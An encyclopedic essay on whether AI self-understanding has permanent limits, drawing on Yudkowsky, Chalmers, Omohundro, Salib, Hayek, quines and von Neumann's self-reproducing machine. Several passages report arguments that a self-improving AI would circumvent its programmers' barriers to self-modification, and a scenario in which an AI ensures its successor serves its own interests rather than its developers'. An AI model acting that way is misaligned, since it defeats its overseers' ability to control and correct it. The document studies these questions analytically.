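# Whether limits on self-understanding are permanent or vanish with superintelligence

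## The dispute and the meanings of self-understanding

In the study of artificial intelligence, self-understanding is an agent's knowledge of the program it runs, what it will do next and why, and what would happen if someone altered it. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, whether a person, a chess program or a future machine. No agent known today has much of this knowledge. People cannot inspect their own neurons, and the AI systems of 2026 reach their answers through computations that neither they nor their makers can fully follow. Writers on AI disagree about whether a superintelligence would overcome this ignorance or whether every mind shares it.

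Some people expect a capable enough agent to understand its own workings and rebuild itself at will. This expectation is part of Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and modify itself. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, presents a more recent version. OpenBrain's system Agent-4 starts out, like human researchers, with little knowledge of how an AI's goals work and only a few ad hoc methods for changing them. But it runs as 300,000 copies, each a superhuman researcher. The copies study tiny networks, find out which of their techniques still work on larger ones, and then apply those techniques to Agent-4 itself. In November 2027, Agent-4 understands its own cognition and rewrites much of its tangled circuitry as readable code. The result, Agent-5, is smarter and faster. On this view, an agent's ignorance of itself is an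 engineering problem that enough skilled labour will solve.

Others think that an agent's knowledge of itself must stay partial, however capable the agent becomes. Roman Yampolskiy (2015) collected the reasons for this view in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. His simplest example is the squirrel, which lacks the mental capacity to understand how a squirrel's brain works. Becoming smarter may not help, since a smarter brain is also harder to understand, and Yampolskiy suggests that a system able to analyse itself completely at the start could lose that ability as it improves. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron in the tall tales who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. His other reasons come from logic and the theory of computation and, if they hold, apply to any machine.

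Whether limits on self-understanding are permanent affects which traits and values could last among advanced agents that compete with one another. An agent that can see every part of itself and tell what each part does can remove whatever does not help it compete. Without that understanding, it must leave much of itself alone, because something else may depend on a part that looks useless.

### Superintelligence, trained networks and slack

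*AI 2027* defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described something similar, which he called an "ultraintelligent machine". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

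*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recasts Good's prediction as the question of whether an AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent gains enough from each round to drive the next. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one further neutron. In the first pile, at Chicago in 1942, the figure was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until the operators shut it down. Good's argument requires only that the machine be skilled at designing machines. The idea that it would do this by studying itself is a common addition.

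Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next. Ordinary self-improvement eventually stops producing gains. Yampolskiy gives the example of running a program that speeds up other programs on its own code. It might gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement in this sense had not arrived. Its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May, but they still fell well short of people in judging which goals to pursue. Rewriting one's own program and building one's own successor are both forms of self-redesign.

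The leading AI systems are trained neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which a big system has many billions. Training starts with arbitrary weights. The network is given an example, such as a piece of text with the next word hidden, and each weight is shifted slightly in the direction that would have improved the answer. This procedure, called gradient descent, is repeated an enormous number of times. *AI 2027* describes the network early in training as having little more than reflexes, such as outputting "you" when given "Pleased to meet". By the end, it contains elaborate internal circuitry that no one designed. Programmers write conventional programs in languages that other programmers can read, but a network's weights are very hard to read, though easy to copy. Researchers in a field called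 interpretability try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs.

Slack is the room that competition leaves for traits that do not help an agent win. The term comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and Scott Alexander built on it in his 2020 Slate Star Codex essay *Studies On Slack*. Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals. An eye has three parts, which must evolve in order, and none is of any use until all three are present. An animal needs 1 per cent more food for each part it has. Under perfect competition, where the fittest always survive and the least fit always die, an animal with only the first part dies. Eyes therefore never appear, although an animal with complete eyes would outcompete all the others. If competition eases, perhaps because a natural disaster has emptied the land and there is food for everyone, animals with one useless part may survive long enough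 for a descendant to acquire the others.

Alexander's animals show how slack can eventually be useful, but the definition also covers traits that never become useful, as long as competition is too weak to eliminate them. Other writers use the word more broadly. *Another look at slack*, a later philosophical treatment, starts from the definition "the absence of binding constraints on behaviour" and finds the word "binding" puzzling, since it is not obvious how a constraint could fail to bind. The narrower sense is enough to connect slack with self-understanding. An agent that redesigns itself can deliberately remove useless parts, as selection removes a third of an eye, but only if it can tell which parts are useless.

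### Five kinds of self-understanding

The preface to Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) loosely defines general AI as systems with, among other things, "a reasonable degree of self-understanding". That phrase could mean at least five things, and the example of a very simple agent is enough to distinguish them.

A chess program might choose a move by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to a depth of six moves. It scores the positions at the end of every line, mainly by counting pieces, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. It can also open a file containing its complete source code.

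Self-description is having a complete copy of one's own program, source code or weights. The chess program has such a copy, and could print it or send it to another computer without understanding what the lines mean. Yampolskiy observes that people are in a comparable position, since human programmers carry their own source code as DNA but still do not understand how it produces their intelligence.

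Self-prediction is knowing what one will do or conclude before doing or concluding it. The program's source file and the position on the board together determine its next move, so the program could find the move by running the code on the position. But that is also how it chooses a move, so by the time it has the prediction, it has already made the choice. It can sometimes foresee its move without searching, such as when its king is in check and only one reply is legal. It can also make some predictions without a self-description, since a log of past games would let it forecast its usual opening move even if someone had deleted the source file.

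Self-explanation is having a model, simpler than oneself, of what produces one's behaviour. For the chess program, the model might be that it looks six moves ahead and counts pieces, so it overlooks sacrifices that pay off on the eighth move. The program has no such model, though a human programmer could easily extract one from the source code. If the programmer added a module that contained this model in usable form, so that the program searched more deeply whenever a sacrifice was possible, the program would have a modest self-explanation. It would keep that self-explanation even if the source file disappeared, but it still could not name its next move in advance.

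People who build chess machines are used to being able to explain how a machine chooses its moves without being able to predict them. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew what criterion it used to choose moves and that it would try to win, but not where it would move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making those moves themselves. So in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent one will do.

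Self-certification is establishing that one's own reasoning, or a successor's, is sound. For the chess program, this would include establishing that a checkmate in four exists whenever it announces one. The program can recheck any single announcement by going through the replies again, but it would use the same routine, so a bug that produced a false announcement the first time would confirm it the second. Assurance about every position at once requires a proof about the routine itself, which a program that only plays chess cannot construct. The one-sentence model of its play would not supply that proof either.

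Certification is most needed when an agent designs a successor more intelligent than itself. Vinge's principle implies that the agent cannot know exactly what the successor will do, so it must approve the design without that knowledge. It can hope to establish something general, such as that the successor will always pursue the same goal as the agent.

Change-prediction is knowing what a given change to oneself would do. Some changes are easy to predict. The chess program would play the same moves in half the time on a processor twice as fast. But suppose one line of its source code values a bishop at three pawns. The program could find that line, and even have a correct model of what the number is for, without knowing whether 3.2 would win more games. Chess programmers settle such questions by playing the new version against the old one thousands of times. They learn which version wins more,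 but often not why.

Knowing the effects of a change is not enough to determine whether the change is good. Yampolskiy argues that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in some areas comes with a loss in others. He asks how to rank two programs if one is better at chess and the other at poker.

### Permanent, moving and removable limits

A permanent limit applies to every agent, however capable. For example, no compression method can shorten every file and still recover each original. There are 2^n different files of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter files, so at least two of the originals would share a compressed version, and even a superintelligence could not tell from it which one to restore.

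Outside mathematics it is harder to be sure that a limit is permanent. In a chaotic system, for example, tiny differences in the starting state grow until any forecast fails, and AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* treats this as a barrier even for a superintelligence. AI Impacts adds that in some chaotic systems not even the statistics of the motion can be predicted reliably, though a superintelligence might find patterns there that people have missed. Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), suspects that the supposed limits in chaos theory come from a failure to analyse all the elements of the systems. He thinks Gödel's theorem, which concerns statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove, is a more valid intrinsic limit. He considers it close to his own idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to learn the outcome of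 some processes is to go through the steps.

A moving limit is one that every agent meets when it studies itself, though a more capable agent could get past it from outside. A diarist who tries to record everything she does, including writing the diary, never catches up, because each sentence she writes is one more event to record. A clerk who wrote fast enough could keep a complete record of the diarist, but not of himself. A still faster clerk could keep a complete record of him, but would have the same trouble recording himself.

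The chess program cannot predict its next move before it has finished choosing it. A computer ten times as fast, running the same code on the same position, would find the move well before the program did, but installing the program on that computer would not let it predict its own move in advance. An outside predictor does not have to be smarter than the program. One reader commenting on Arbital's article points out that a person with unlimited time could in principle work out Deep Blue's exact moves by doing all its computations on paper.

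A removable limit is one that more capability, better tools or a cleaner design would eliminate. Before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, nobody could see the bones in their own living hand. Similarly, the chess program could not explain itself until a programmer added a module. *AI 2027* treats the obscurity of trained networks as a removable limit, comparing Agent-4's work on its own circuits to an engineer reducing messy code to a few elegant lines.

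A limit on self-understanding is removable if an agent that gains capability can then understand more of its own workings. If the agent comes to understand only other agents better, and itself no better than before, the limit has moved. The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse because extra capability helps in both cases.

### Why the question needs five answers

The chess program faces no limit on describing itself, because its file is on the disk. Its limit on explaining itself is removable, and its limit on predicting itself seems to be a moving one. A single answer to whether the program can understand itself would average these three results. The same is true of a superintelligence, so we have to ask separately for each kind of self-understanding whether its limits are permanent.

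The arguments need sorting in the same way. Yampolskiy sets out his obstacles close together, as reasons to doubt that recursive self-improvement is possible, but they concern different kinds of knowledge:

- He argues that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, with none left over to record the result. This bears first of all on self-description.
- His remark that an agent "cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first" is about self-prediction.
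- The squirrel lacks a self-explanation.
- He cites Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove concerning its own proofs, as an obstacle to checking that a modified program still has its original goal. That is a matter of self-certification.
- He notes that nobody has solved the problem of testing for intelligence above the tester's own level. An agent that wants to know whether an alteration would make it smarter runs into this problem, which belongs to change-prediction.

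These obstacles are separate. Refuting the argument about memory would not affect Löb's theorem, and proving that no agent can foresee its own thoughts would not settle whether an agent could explain them afterwards.

The optimistic case can be divided in the same way. In November 2027, Agent-4 gains an account of how its circuits work (self-explanation) and enough knowledge of what rewriting them would do to make itself smarter (change-prediction). It presumably had self-description long before then, through access to a complete copy of its weights. It also needs some form of self-certification to make sure that Agent-5 will serve Agent-4's interests. A reader could accept all of this and still doubt that Agent-5 knows what it will conclude before it has concluded it.

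## The argument that capable agents will come to understand themselves

Agent-4's rise in *AI 2027* follows the steps of an argument whose oldest part dates from 1965. No single author sets out the whole of it, but the pieces fit together like this:

1. A capable AI has a copy of its own program, or can get one.
2. Whatever the AI's builders could do with that program, an AI of equal skill can also do.
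3. Each gain in intelligence brings further improvements within reach, enough of them to produce the next gain.
4. Nothing blocks the process, whether a natural limit, a shortage of resources, a prohibition or the AI's own reluctance.
5. Therefore capable AIs end up able to change themselves freely.

The conclusion is about self-redesign and does not include understanding. Premise 1 gives the AI only a description of itself. If the AI is also to have an explanation of how it works, and to know what its changes would do, these must come from premise 2 or premise 3. Readers can easily assume the understanding is part of the conclusion because the argument brings to mind a programmer editing a program, and programmers usually know what the lines they edit are for.

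### Good's designers

The idea of the intelligence explosion in premise 3 comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good thought that people would have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could design an ultraintelligent machine, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons might store memories and meanings. But he expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he expected his theory to explain only part of its behaviour. Its makers would teach it by positive and negative reinforcement, much as people teach a child. They might not need to know in detail how it handled meaning, since the network would largely take care of that if they chose its parameters well, which they would do by successive approximation.

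Good's intelligence explosion starts from a machine that its designers only partly understand. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use to design their successors.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Premises 1 and 2 come from Yudkowsky (2002), *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which appeared in Goertzel and Pennachin's collection in 2007. The paper begins by contrasting evolution with deliberate design. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter units called codons. The 64 codons encode only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many of them are redundant. Yudkowsky argues that evolution has not reassigned a redundant codon to a new amino acid because the change would wreck almost everything built on the old code unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment. Evolution cannot coordinate such changes, whereas human designers do so routinely.

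Evolution produced people and left them unable to examine their own neurons. A seed AI would be better off in both respects, because intelligent designers would build it and it could inspect and edit its own code.

Yudkowsky measures an AI's progress by its "holonic" understanding. He takes the word from the writer Arthur Koestler and applies it to structures in which each thing is both a whole with parts of its own and a part of some larger whole. In the chess program described earlier, the routine that counts pieces is a whole made up of loops and additions. It is also a part of the routine that scores positions, which is in turn a part of the one that chooses moves. To understand the piece counter holonically is to know both how the additions produce a count and what the program needs the count for. Yudkowsky distinguishes four stages, which he calls epochs:

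1. The AI can rewrite code without changing the algorithm. Optimizing compilers, the tools that turn a programmer's text into fast machine instructions, already do this, and Yudkowsky does not count it as understanding in any real sense.
2. The AI can change an algorithm to suit a simple idea of what the code is for. Programmers often use a stack, a store from which the last item put in is the first to come out. There are two common ways to build one, as a linked list or as an array, and an AI at this stage would know what the two have in common.
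3. The AI can connect simple measures of mental usefulness, such as how fast it retrieves a concept, to particular algorithms. It can therefore invent new algorithms and test them, though they may be no better than the old ones.
4. The AI has a concept of intelligence as the product of its whole system. It can draw a continuous line from that concept, through what it observes of its own thinking, down to its source code and stored data. It can invent a process that contributes to intelligence in a new way and fit it into the rest.

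An AI at the fourth stage could explain its own workings down to the code. To make a new process work with the old ones, it would need to predict the effects of changes fairly well. Even then, Yudkowsky adds, its inventions might not improve on what it already had.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to move through these stages gradually. A weak AI would understand only small parts of itself, and would work on them towards goals that its programmers had explained. As it improved, it could take on larger parts. He insisted that this early weakness has nothing to do with self-reference, because a stupid AI would have the same trouble with any complex system. If he is right, limits on self-explanation can be removed, because an AI that becomes better at understanding complicated things becomes better at understanding itself. This does not follow if the self is a special case, or if it grows more complicated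 at each step.

The equal-skill argument starts from the assumption that people can build an AI and improve it until it is roughly as intelligent as they are. Yudkowsky calls it "the height of biological chauvinism" to claim that this AI could never master the "(humanly solved) programming problem" of improving its own source code. The AI might even master the problem early. People did not evolve to write programs, and Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a painter who has no visual cortex and must place one pixel at a time. Designers could give an AI a sense for code as immediate as our sense of sight, and it would also have a computer's speed and immunity to boredom.

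Yudkowsky later used the nuclear pile to illustrate the question of whether the AI would then keep improving. Here he compares self-improvement to climbing a ladder, where the improvements the AI can see from each rung must be enough to lift it to the next. In 2002 he wrote that nobody had any idea where open-ended self-improvement would begin, so Premise 3 was a conjecture even for Yudkowsky, who did the most to develop it.

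### Omohundro on motives and barriers

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI able to study and improve itself would probably do so, and that its makers were unlikely to prevent it. His argument covers any system that acts to achieve a goal, whether it consists of neural nets, theorem provers or something else. A more efficient algorithm would help such a system for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly altered its goals would, by its present standards, make it behave badly for just as long. The system therefore has strong reasons both to modify itself and to understand itself in detail first. It also has reason to work out exactly what its goals are, since its programmers may have left them implicit in some complicated algorithm.

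Omohundro expects barriers to self-modification to fail. Programmers could deny the system access to its machine code, or give it a revulsion against altering itself. But if self-modification would serve its goals, the system would try to get around either measure. It might build other agents to carry out computations it could not perform itself, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and make its changes there.

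Omohundro also compares self-examination with competition. In a market or an ecosystem, rivals punish only the irrational habits that they are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI would look for every vulnerability that anyone could exploit, and would remove them all if that did not take too many resources. If Omohundro is right, an agent that understands itself would keep fewer irrational habits than one shaped by competition alone.

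These arguments give reason to expect that agents will try to understand themselves, but even an agent with excellent reasons to try may still fail. In that case, Omohundro's own premises suggest caution. If a mistaken change could do harm for the rest of the agent's existence, an agent that cannot tell what a circuit does should be slow to change it. His workarounds do not supply the missing knowledge, because a system that writes a new layer on top of its old code can act differently without learning how the old code works.

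### Chalmers and his obstacles

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He considers a machine more intelligent than any human, which designs a machine more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount. That machine does the same, and after enough steps there is a system as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Each step relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

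His obstacles fall into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles.** Intelligence may have an upper limit not far above the human level, or people may not be clever enough to start the process. Returns may also diminish. A gain of 10 per cent in one generation might lead to 5 per cent in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after. In that case the total gain would never reach 22 per cent, however many generations followed.
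- **Correlation obstacles.** The ability that feeds on itself, perhaps programming, may not bring other abilities along with it. Machines could become extraordinary programmers and remain mediocre at science or diplomacy.
- **Manifestation obstacles.** Machines or people may be able to take the next step and not take it. A war or a shortage of energy could stop them. So could a ban, or a simple lack of inclination.

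Chalmers thinks that the motivational obstacles (prohibition and disinclination) are the most likely to matter. He argues against diminishing returns by pointing out that small differences in design ability can have large effects. Alan Turing was not enormously more intelligent than the average person, but he helped invent the computer, which the average person could not have done.

Chalmers deliberately leaves ignorance of oneself off his list of obstacles to an intelligence explosion. The neural systems engineer Igor Aleksander objected that nobody could design a greater-than-human intelligence without complete self-knowledge and a complete theory of cognition. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that people could copy a brain cell by cell with little theoretical understanding of it. Machine learning and artificial evolution might also reach AI by a path unlike the one that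 produced human intelligence, so designers would not need to understand themselves to follow it. This seems right, and the success of trained networks since then supports it. But because this reply makes the intelligence explosion independent of self-understanding, Chalmers's argument could be sound even if the system it ends with did not understand how it works.

An account of AI development from the Future of Humanity Institute describes AI technologies improving recursively across many distributed systems, some of which develop new ones as a service. It contrasts this with "self-improvement internal to opaque, unitary agents". In this distributed process, research and development could accelerate for years without any one system examining itself.

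The claim that superintelligent agents will understand themselves therefore needs its own argument. In Chalmers's terms, self-understanding is another ability that may or may not correlate with skill at design. The argument would need something like the proportionality thesis, but about self-understanding, with each gain in intelligence improving an agent's grasp of its own workings at least as much as it complicates them. Yampolskiy's squirrel example suggests the opposite. Chalmers does not discuss the matter. He was a little disappointed that none of the commentators on his article concentrated even on the original thesis, since he thought the prospects for a full explosion might depend largely on it.

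### What equal skill gives the builders of trained networks

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss self-modification in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that present AIs cannot remake themselves at will, and understand "the mess of weights inside themselves" no better than we understand our own neurons. They expect this to change as AIs get smarter, and suggest two ways it could happen, while allowing for others. AIs may become clever enough to understand and edit their weights, or an AI produced by gradient descent may work out how to build a far more comprehensible AI that can understand itself.

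The page's main concern is that the AI would use this power to repair whatever it regarded as a flaw, which might include the traits that people most hoped it would keep. An AI with something like human curiosity, for instance, might replace it with a more efficient calculation of how much new information is worth. Self-understanding could therefore eliminate a trait even without competitors. But the AI would first have to find the circuits that produce the curiosity and know what else depends on them.

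Yudkowsky and Soares do not repeat the equal-skill argument on that page, and it would not help them much if they did. In 2002 the argument concerned a mind that programmers had built from subsystems they had designed. They knew what each subsystem was for and could explain it to the AI. An AI as capable as its programmers could presumably learn what they already knew, just as a new employee learns a company's software.

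The builders of a trained network know how to write the training program, gather the data, choose the settings and measure the results, but they understand only fragments of how the finished weights turn a question into an answer. If people can train a better network, an AI of equal skill can too, and that is enough for an AI to produce improved successors. But people cannot explain how the network works, so the same reasoning does not show whether an AI of equal skill could. Yudkowsky described a programming problem that humans had solved, which was improving a program that its programmers understood, and nobody has solved the corresponding problem for trained networks.

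The problem for a trained network arises at the last of his four stages. Such a network does have source code in the ordinary sense, namely the program that trains it and the program that runs it. At the first stage, an AI could make both programs faster without changing what they compute. It could also replace one training method with another that serves the same purpose, and invent new methods and see which ones give better scores, which covers the second stage and much of the third. At the fourth stage, it would have to understand how its idea of intelligence connects, step by step, to the code and the stored data, and it lacks that understanding of the weights. LessWrong's wiki entry on seed AI defines it as an AI that recursively rewrites its own source code, and notes that machine learning had not given earlier systems the ability to understand their own programming. In a trained network,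 even a perfect understanding of the source code would leave most of the mind unexplained.

This narrows premise 2 but does not refute it. An AI as skilled as human interpretability researchers would inherit their findings about networks like itself, so it could explain itself about as well as they could, and would improve as they did. It would also have advantages they lack. Some facts about networks may be unknown only because finding them is long, tedious work, and Agent-4's 300,000 copies could do a great deal of it. The sense for code that Yudkowsky imagined might have an equivalent for weights, although it would be harder to design because a program's text is divided into functions that someone chose for a reason, while a table of weights has no such visible divisions.

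An AI with these advantages has surpassed its builders in at least some respects. A defender who appeals to them is therefore no longer arguing from equal skill, but from premise 3, the conjecture that further gains in ability will eventually be enough. That conjecture may well be true, but the charge of biological chauvinism is no longer persuasive. Someone who doubts that an AI could read its own weights is not reserving a special talent for humans, because humans cannot read them either.

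### Building a more comprehensible successor

The second of Yudkowsky and Soares's two ways does not involve the weights. An AI that cannot understand itself might still design a system that can understand itself, just as people wrote chess programs they could explain long before they could explain how a person plays chess. Chalmers's discussion of correlation allows for this, using happiness as an example. Skill at design may have little to do with how happy the designer is, but it could easily correlate with the ability to create happy systems. Similarly, a designer's skill might not help it understand itself but still enable it to build machines that understand themselves.

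This is the best reply to the objection about trained networks. The designer would have to meet two requirements, and even then might not go ahead.

The designer must find a design that is both comprehensible and highly capable. People spent decades trying to write intelligence by hand, and in 2010 Chalmers already doubted that direct programming would be the way to AI. In a 2002 paper, Yudkowsky explains part of the difficulty. He argues that intelligence depends on many specialised parts that rely on one another, and that AI researchers repeatedly failed because they left out parts they wrongly thought irrelevant. He advises anyone tidying up the design of the human mind to do it with "a healthy dose of anxiety" about omitting something important. An AI designing a tidy successor would face the same risk. It could learn which parts matter by studying its own weights, but that is the task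 it was trying to avoid. Otherwise it needs a better general theory of intelligence than any that people have produced. A superintelligence might find one. An AI merely equal to its builders would start with their methods, which produce opaque networks, and might settle for a successor only somewhat easier to understand.

The designer must also pass on its goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AI contemplating a more capable successor is in the same position as people contemplating a more capable AI. He imagines an AI with the goal of making paper clips that builds a stronger AI and gives it a copy of this goal. If the original goal credits the first AI only for clips it makes itself, the copy credits the second AI only for its own clips, and the first AI has built a superior competitor for the world's steel. Salib considers a remedy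 in which the two systems share a single goal function, stored in one place, so that one cannot succeed while the other fails.

To write its values into a transparent successor, an AI would first have to locate them. Salib notes that an AI could at least potentially inspect an objective written by programmers, but that trained systems also develop subgoals of their own, and that in 2024 nobody knew how to determine which subgoals a given system had. An AI whose priorities are scattered through its weights cannot simply copy them into a readable program. It could train the successor to imitate its choices, but it would then have to trust the imitation in situations where it had never made a choice. Building a successor therefore brings back part of the problem of understanding the weights.

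Salib's main point is that these difficulties give an AI a reason to refuse to improve itself. He thinks the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. Human-level intelligence is evidently enough to recognise the danger, since people have done so, but people still find alignment hard. He therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human level would prefer to wait, and that progress would level off for a time if the decision were theirs.

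Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that the machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. Salib would not accept this solution, because he thinks an AI that modifies its own code has much the same alignment problem as one that builds a separate successor. Chalmers allows that machines might see that creating successors was against their interests, but a singularity proponent could answer that one machine that greatly valued creating more intelligent machines would be enough, at least if it came first. Salib recognises a similar danger in arms races, where each AI might improve itself for fear that the others will. He answers that AIs may find it easier than people do to cooperate in holding back, and cites recent work in algorithmic game theory.

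Salib's case for waiting weakens as AIs get better at alignment. An AI that could read its own goals, and build a successor whose goals it could also read, would face much less risk. The AIs that understand themselves least have the most reason to hold back. If they build a successor, it might gain the self-understanding they lack, but its goals may differ from theirs.

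## Whether a mind can hold a complete description of itself

The case for self-understanding starts with a capable AI that has a copy of its own program. Some people think no mind could have a complete description of itself, because it would have to store the description inside itself, and a whole does not fit inside one of its parts.

According to the containment argument, a complete self-description leads to a regress. The description must cover everything in the agent, including its memory. Since the agent stores the description in its memory, the description must also cover itself, including the part that describes itself, and so on without end. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), Yampolskiy argues that a self-model fills all the memory a system has, and that extra memory would not help because any memory the system can write to becomes part of the system and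 must be included in the model too.

People have raised the same objection to machines that build copies of themselves. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter from a NASA study of such machines, includes a version in which the machine has no description of itself and must inspect itself instead. In this version, the inspecting part cannot inspect itself, so the inspection is never complete. The chapter's answer is that a machine with several inspecting parts could share the work among them.

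The containment argument fails for an agent's program, but it is partly right about the contents of the agent's memory at a given moment. The program can stay the same for years, while the contents of memory change at every step.

### Hayek's classifying brain

The economist Friedrich Hayek attempted a numerical proof of a similar limit in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about psychology. He thought of the brain as an apparatus for classifying things, and his argument has four premises:

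1. To explain something is to classify it, or to model it by classifying many elements together.
2. The complexity of an object is the number of headings under which it falls.
3. An apparatus that classifies objects must be able to respond differently to any two that differ under even one heading.
4. The complexity of the apparatus is the number of different responses it can make.

Suppose an apparatus classifies objects under ten headings, and each object either falls under a heading or does not. An object then has a complexity of at most 10. The apparatus needs a separate response for each of the 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of headings. An apparatus is therefore always more complex than the objects it classifies, and Hayek concludes that no brain can fully explain anything as complex as itself.

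This conclusion assumes that a machine able to make many responses must also be complicated to describe. One of Hayek's own examples casts doubt on that assumption. A machine that sorts objects by length must respond differently to many lengths, while each object has only one. But the machine also has a length, so another machine of the same make could sort it too.

Hayek answers that two machines may differ in their response to any one of the 1,024 combinations, so an apparatus that classifies machines needs a heading for each combination. That is correct if the apparatus must be able to tell every possible machine from every other, as the third premise requires. But the third premise is the one that fails, because an agent that wants to explain itself needs a correct description of only one object. It does not need responses for all the other brains it might have had, just as a one-page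 notebook can hold any given page of text without having room for every possible page.

An apparatus can also give a long answer in several short steps. Hayek argues that a calculating machine whose highest number is 999,999,999 cannot show how many different calculations it can perform. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to 999,999,999, and far more with smaller totals. If we count only additions of two different numbers, the machine can perform 250,000,000,000,000,000 of them. That figure has 18 digits, so the machine could display it nine digits at a time.

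Even if the proof worked, it would rule out less than it seems to. Hayek accepted that people could understand the general principle on which the brain works, which would be a self-explanation. He also accepted that a more complex brain could explain ours in detail, though not its own, so the limit would shift as brains became more complex. And he thought it logically possible that people could use that principle to build a machine that reproduced the brain's action and predicted what it would do.

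### A program that contains its own text

Programmers refute the containment argument, as it applies to programs, whenever they write a quine. This is a program that prints its own text without opening its source file. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give an example in the programming language Python. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
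```

The program first stores the 21 characters between the quotation marks under the name `c`. These characters are a template for the whole program, with `%r` marking the gap where the template belongs. The last instruction, `print(c % c)`, fills that gap with the template and prints the result. Python adds quotation marks around the inserted text and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The output is the program's own 41 characters.

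The template contains a gap instead of a copy of itself, so there is no infinite regress. The program fills the gap by using the same 21 characters a second time, as the text to insert.

A longer program can do the same if its template includes the extra instructions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, each new function must appear twice, in the working part of the program and in the description. A complete self-description therefore roughly doubles the size of the program. A program that can open its own source file, like the chess program, needs no second copy, and it can read the file a page at a time using a small part of its memory.

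The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the method is completely general. By his recursion theorem, whatever a program can do with the text of a program, some program does with its own text, such as counting its instructions, searching for a particular line or printing an altered version. More precisely, for any computable procedure that turns each program into another program, at least one program behaves exactly like the program the procedure turns it into. Suppose the procedure turns any program P into a program that counts the instructions in P. Then some program Q behaves exactly like the program that counts the instructions in Q, so Q counts its own instructions.

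A program can even simulate itself. Zhang and colleagues describe one that does so for a set number of steps. The simulated copy may start simulating another copy, but each copy completes fewer steps than the one simulating it, and the nesting ends when the steps run out.

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a universe could contain a computer that simulates the entire universe, including the computer itself. The proof assumes that a computer could calculate how the universe develops, and that the universe can contain a computer capable of any computation, with memory that grows as needed. The simulation would run more slowly than the universe, so people watching it would see themselves after a delay.

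A system can have a complete description of itself and still lack other kinds of self-knowledge. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses Kleene's theorem to show that a deterministic system capable of general computation can contain a complete theory of itself. He adds that such a system still could not predict everything it will do, and that finding the theory is a separate problem, since no general method can infer a system's rules from its behaviour. An AI that can copy its own program file does not have to infer its rules, but having the file does not guarantee that it can prove everything about the program.

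### Von Neumann's machine

The quine describes only its own text, not the computer it runs on. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a physical machine could contain a description of itself. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), a posthumous edition of his work, describes a hypothetical machine floating among a practically unlimited supply of simple parts, which it can pick up and assemble.

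The machine has three components and a tape. A constructor builds whatever a tape describes, a copier duplicates any tape, and a controller directs both. The machine's own tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not the tape itself. To reproduce, the controller first has the copier duplicate the tape. The constructor then follows the tape's instructions to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the duplicate tape to the new machine and releases it. The new machine can then reproduce in the same way.

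*From Idea to Reality*, a history of work on such machines, explains that they avoid a regress by using the tape in two ways. The constructor reads the tape as instructions, while the copier duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it. If the tape had to describe itself, it would also need a description of that description, and so on. The copier avoids this because it can duplicate the tape without a description of it. The quine uses its template in the same two ways, and neither system has to understand itself. In the words of the NASA chapter, von Neumann's machine follows its instructions "without really understanding what it is doing".

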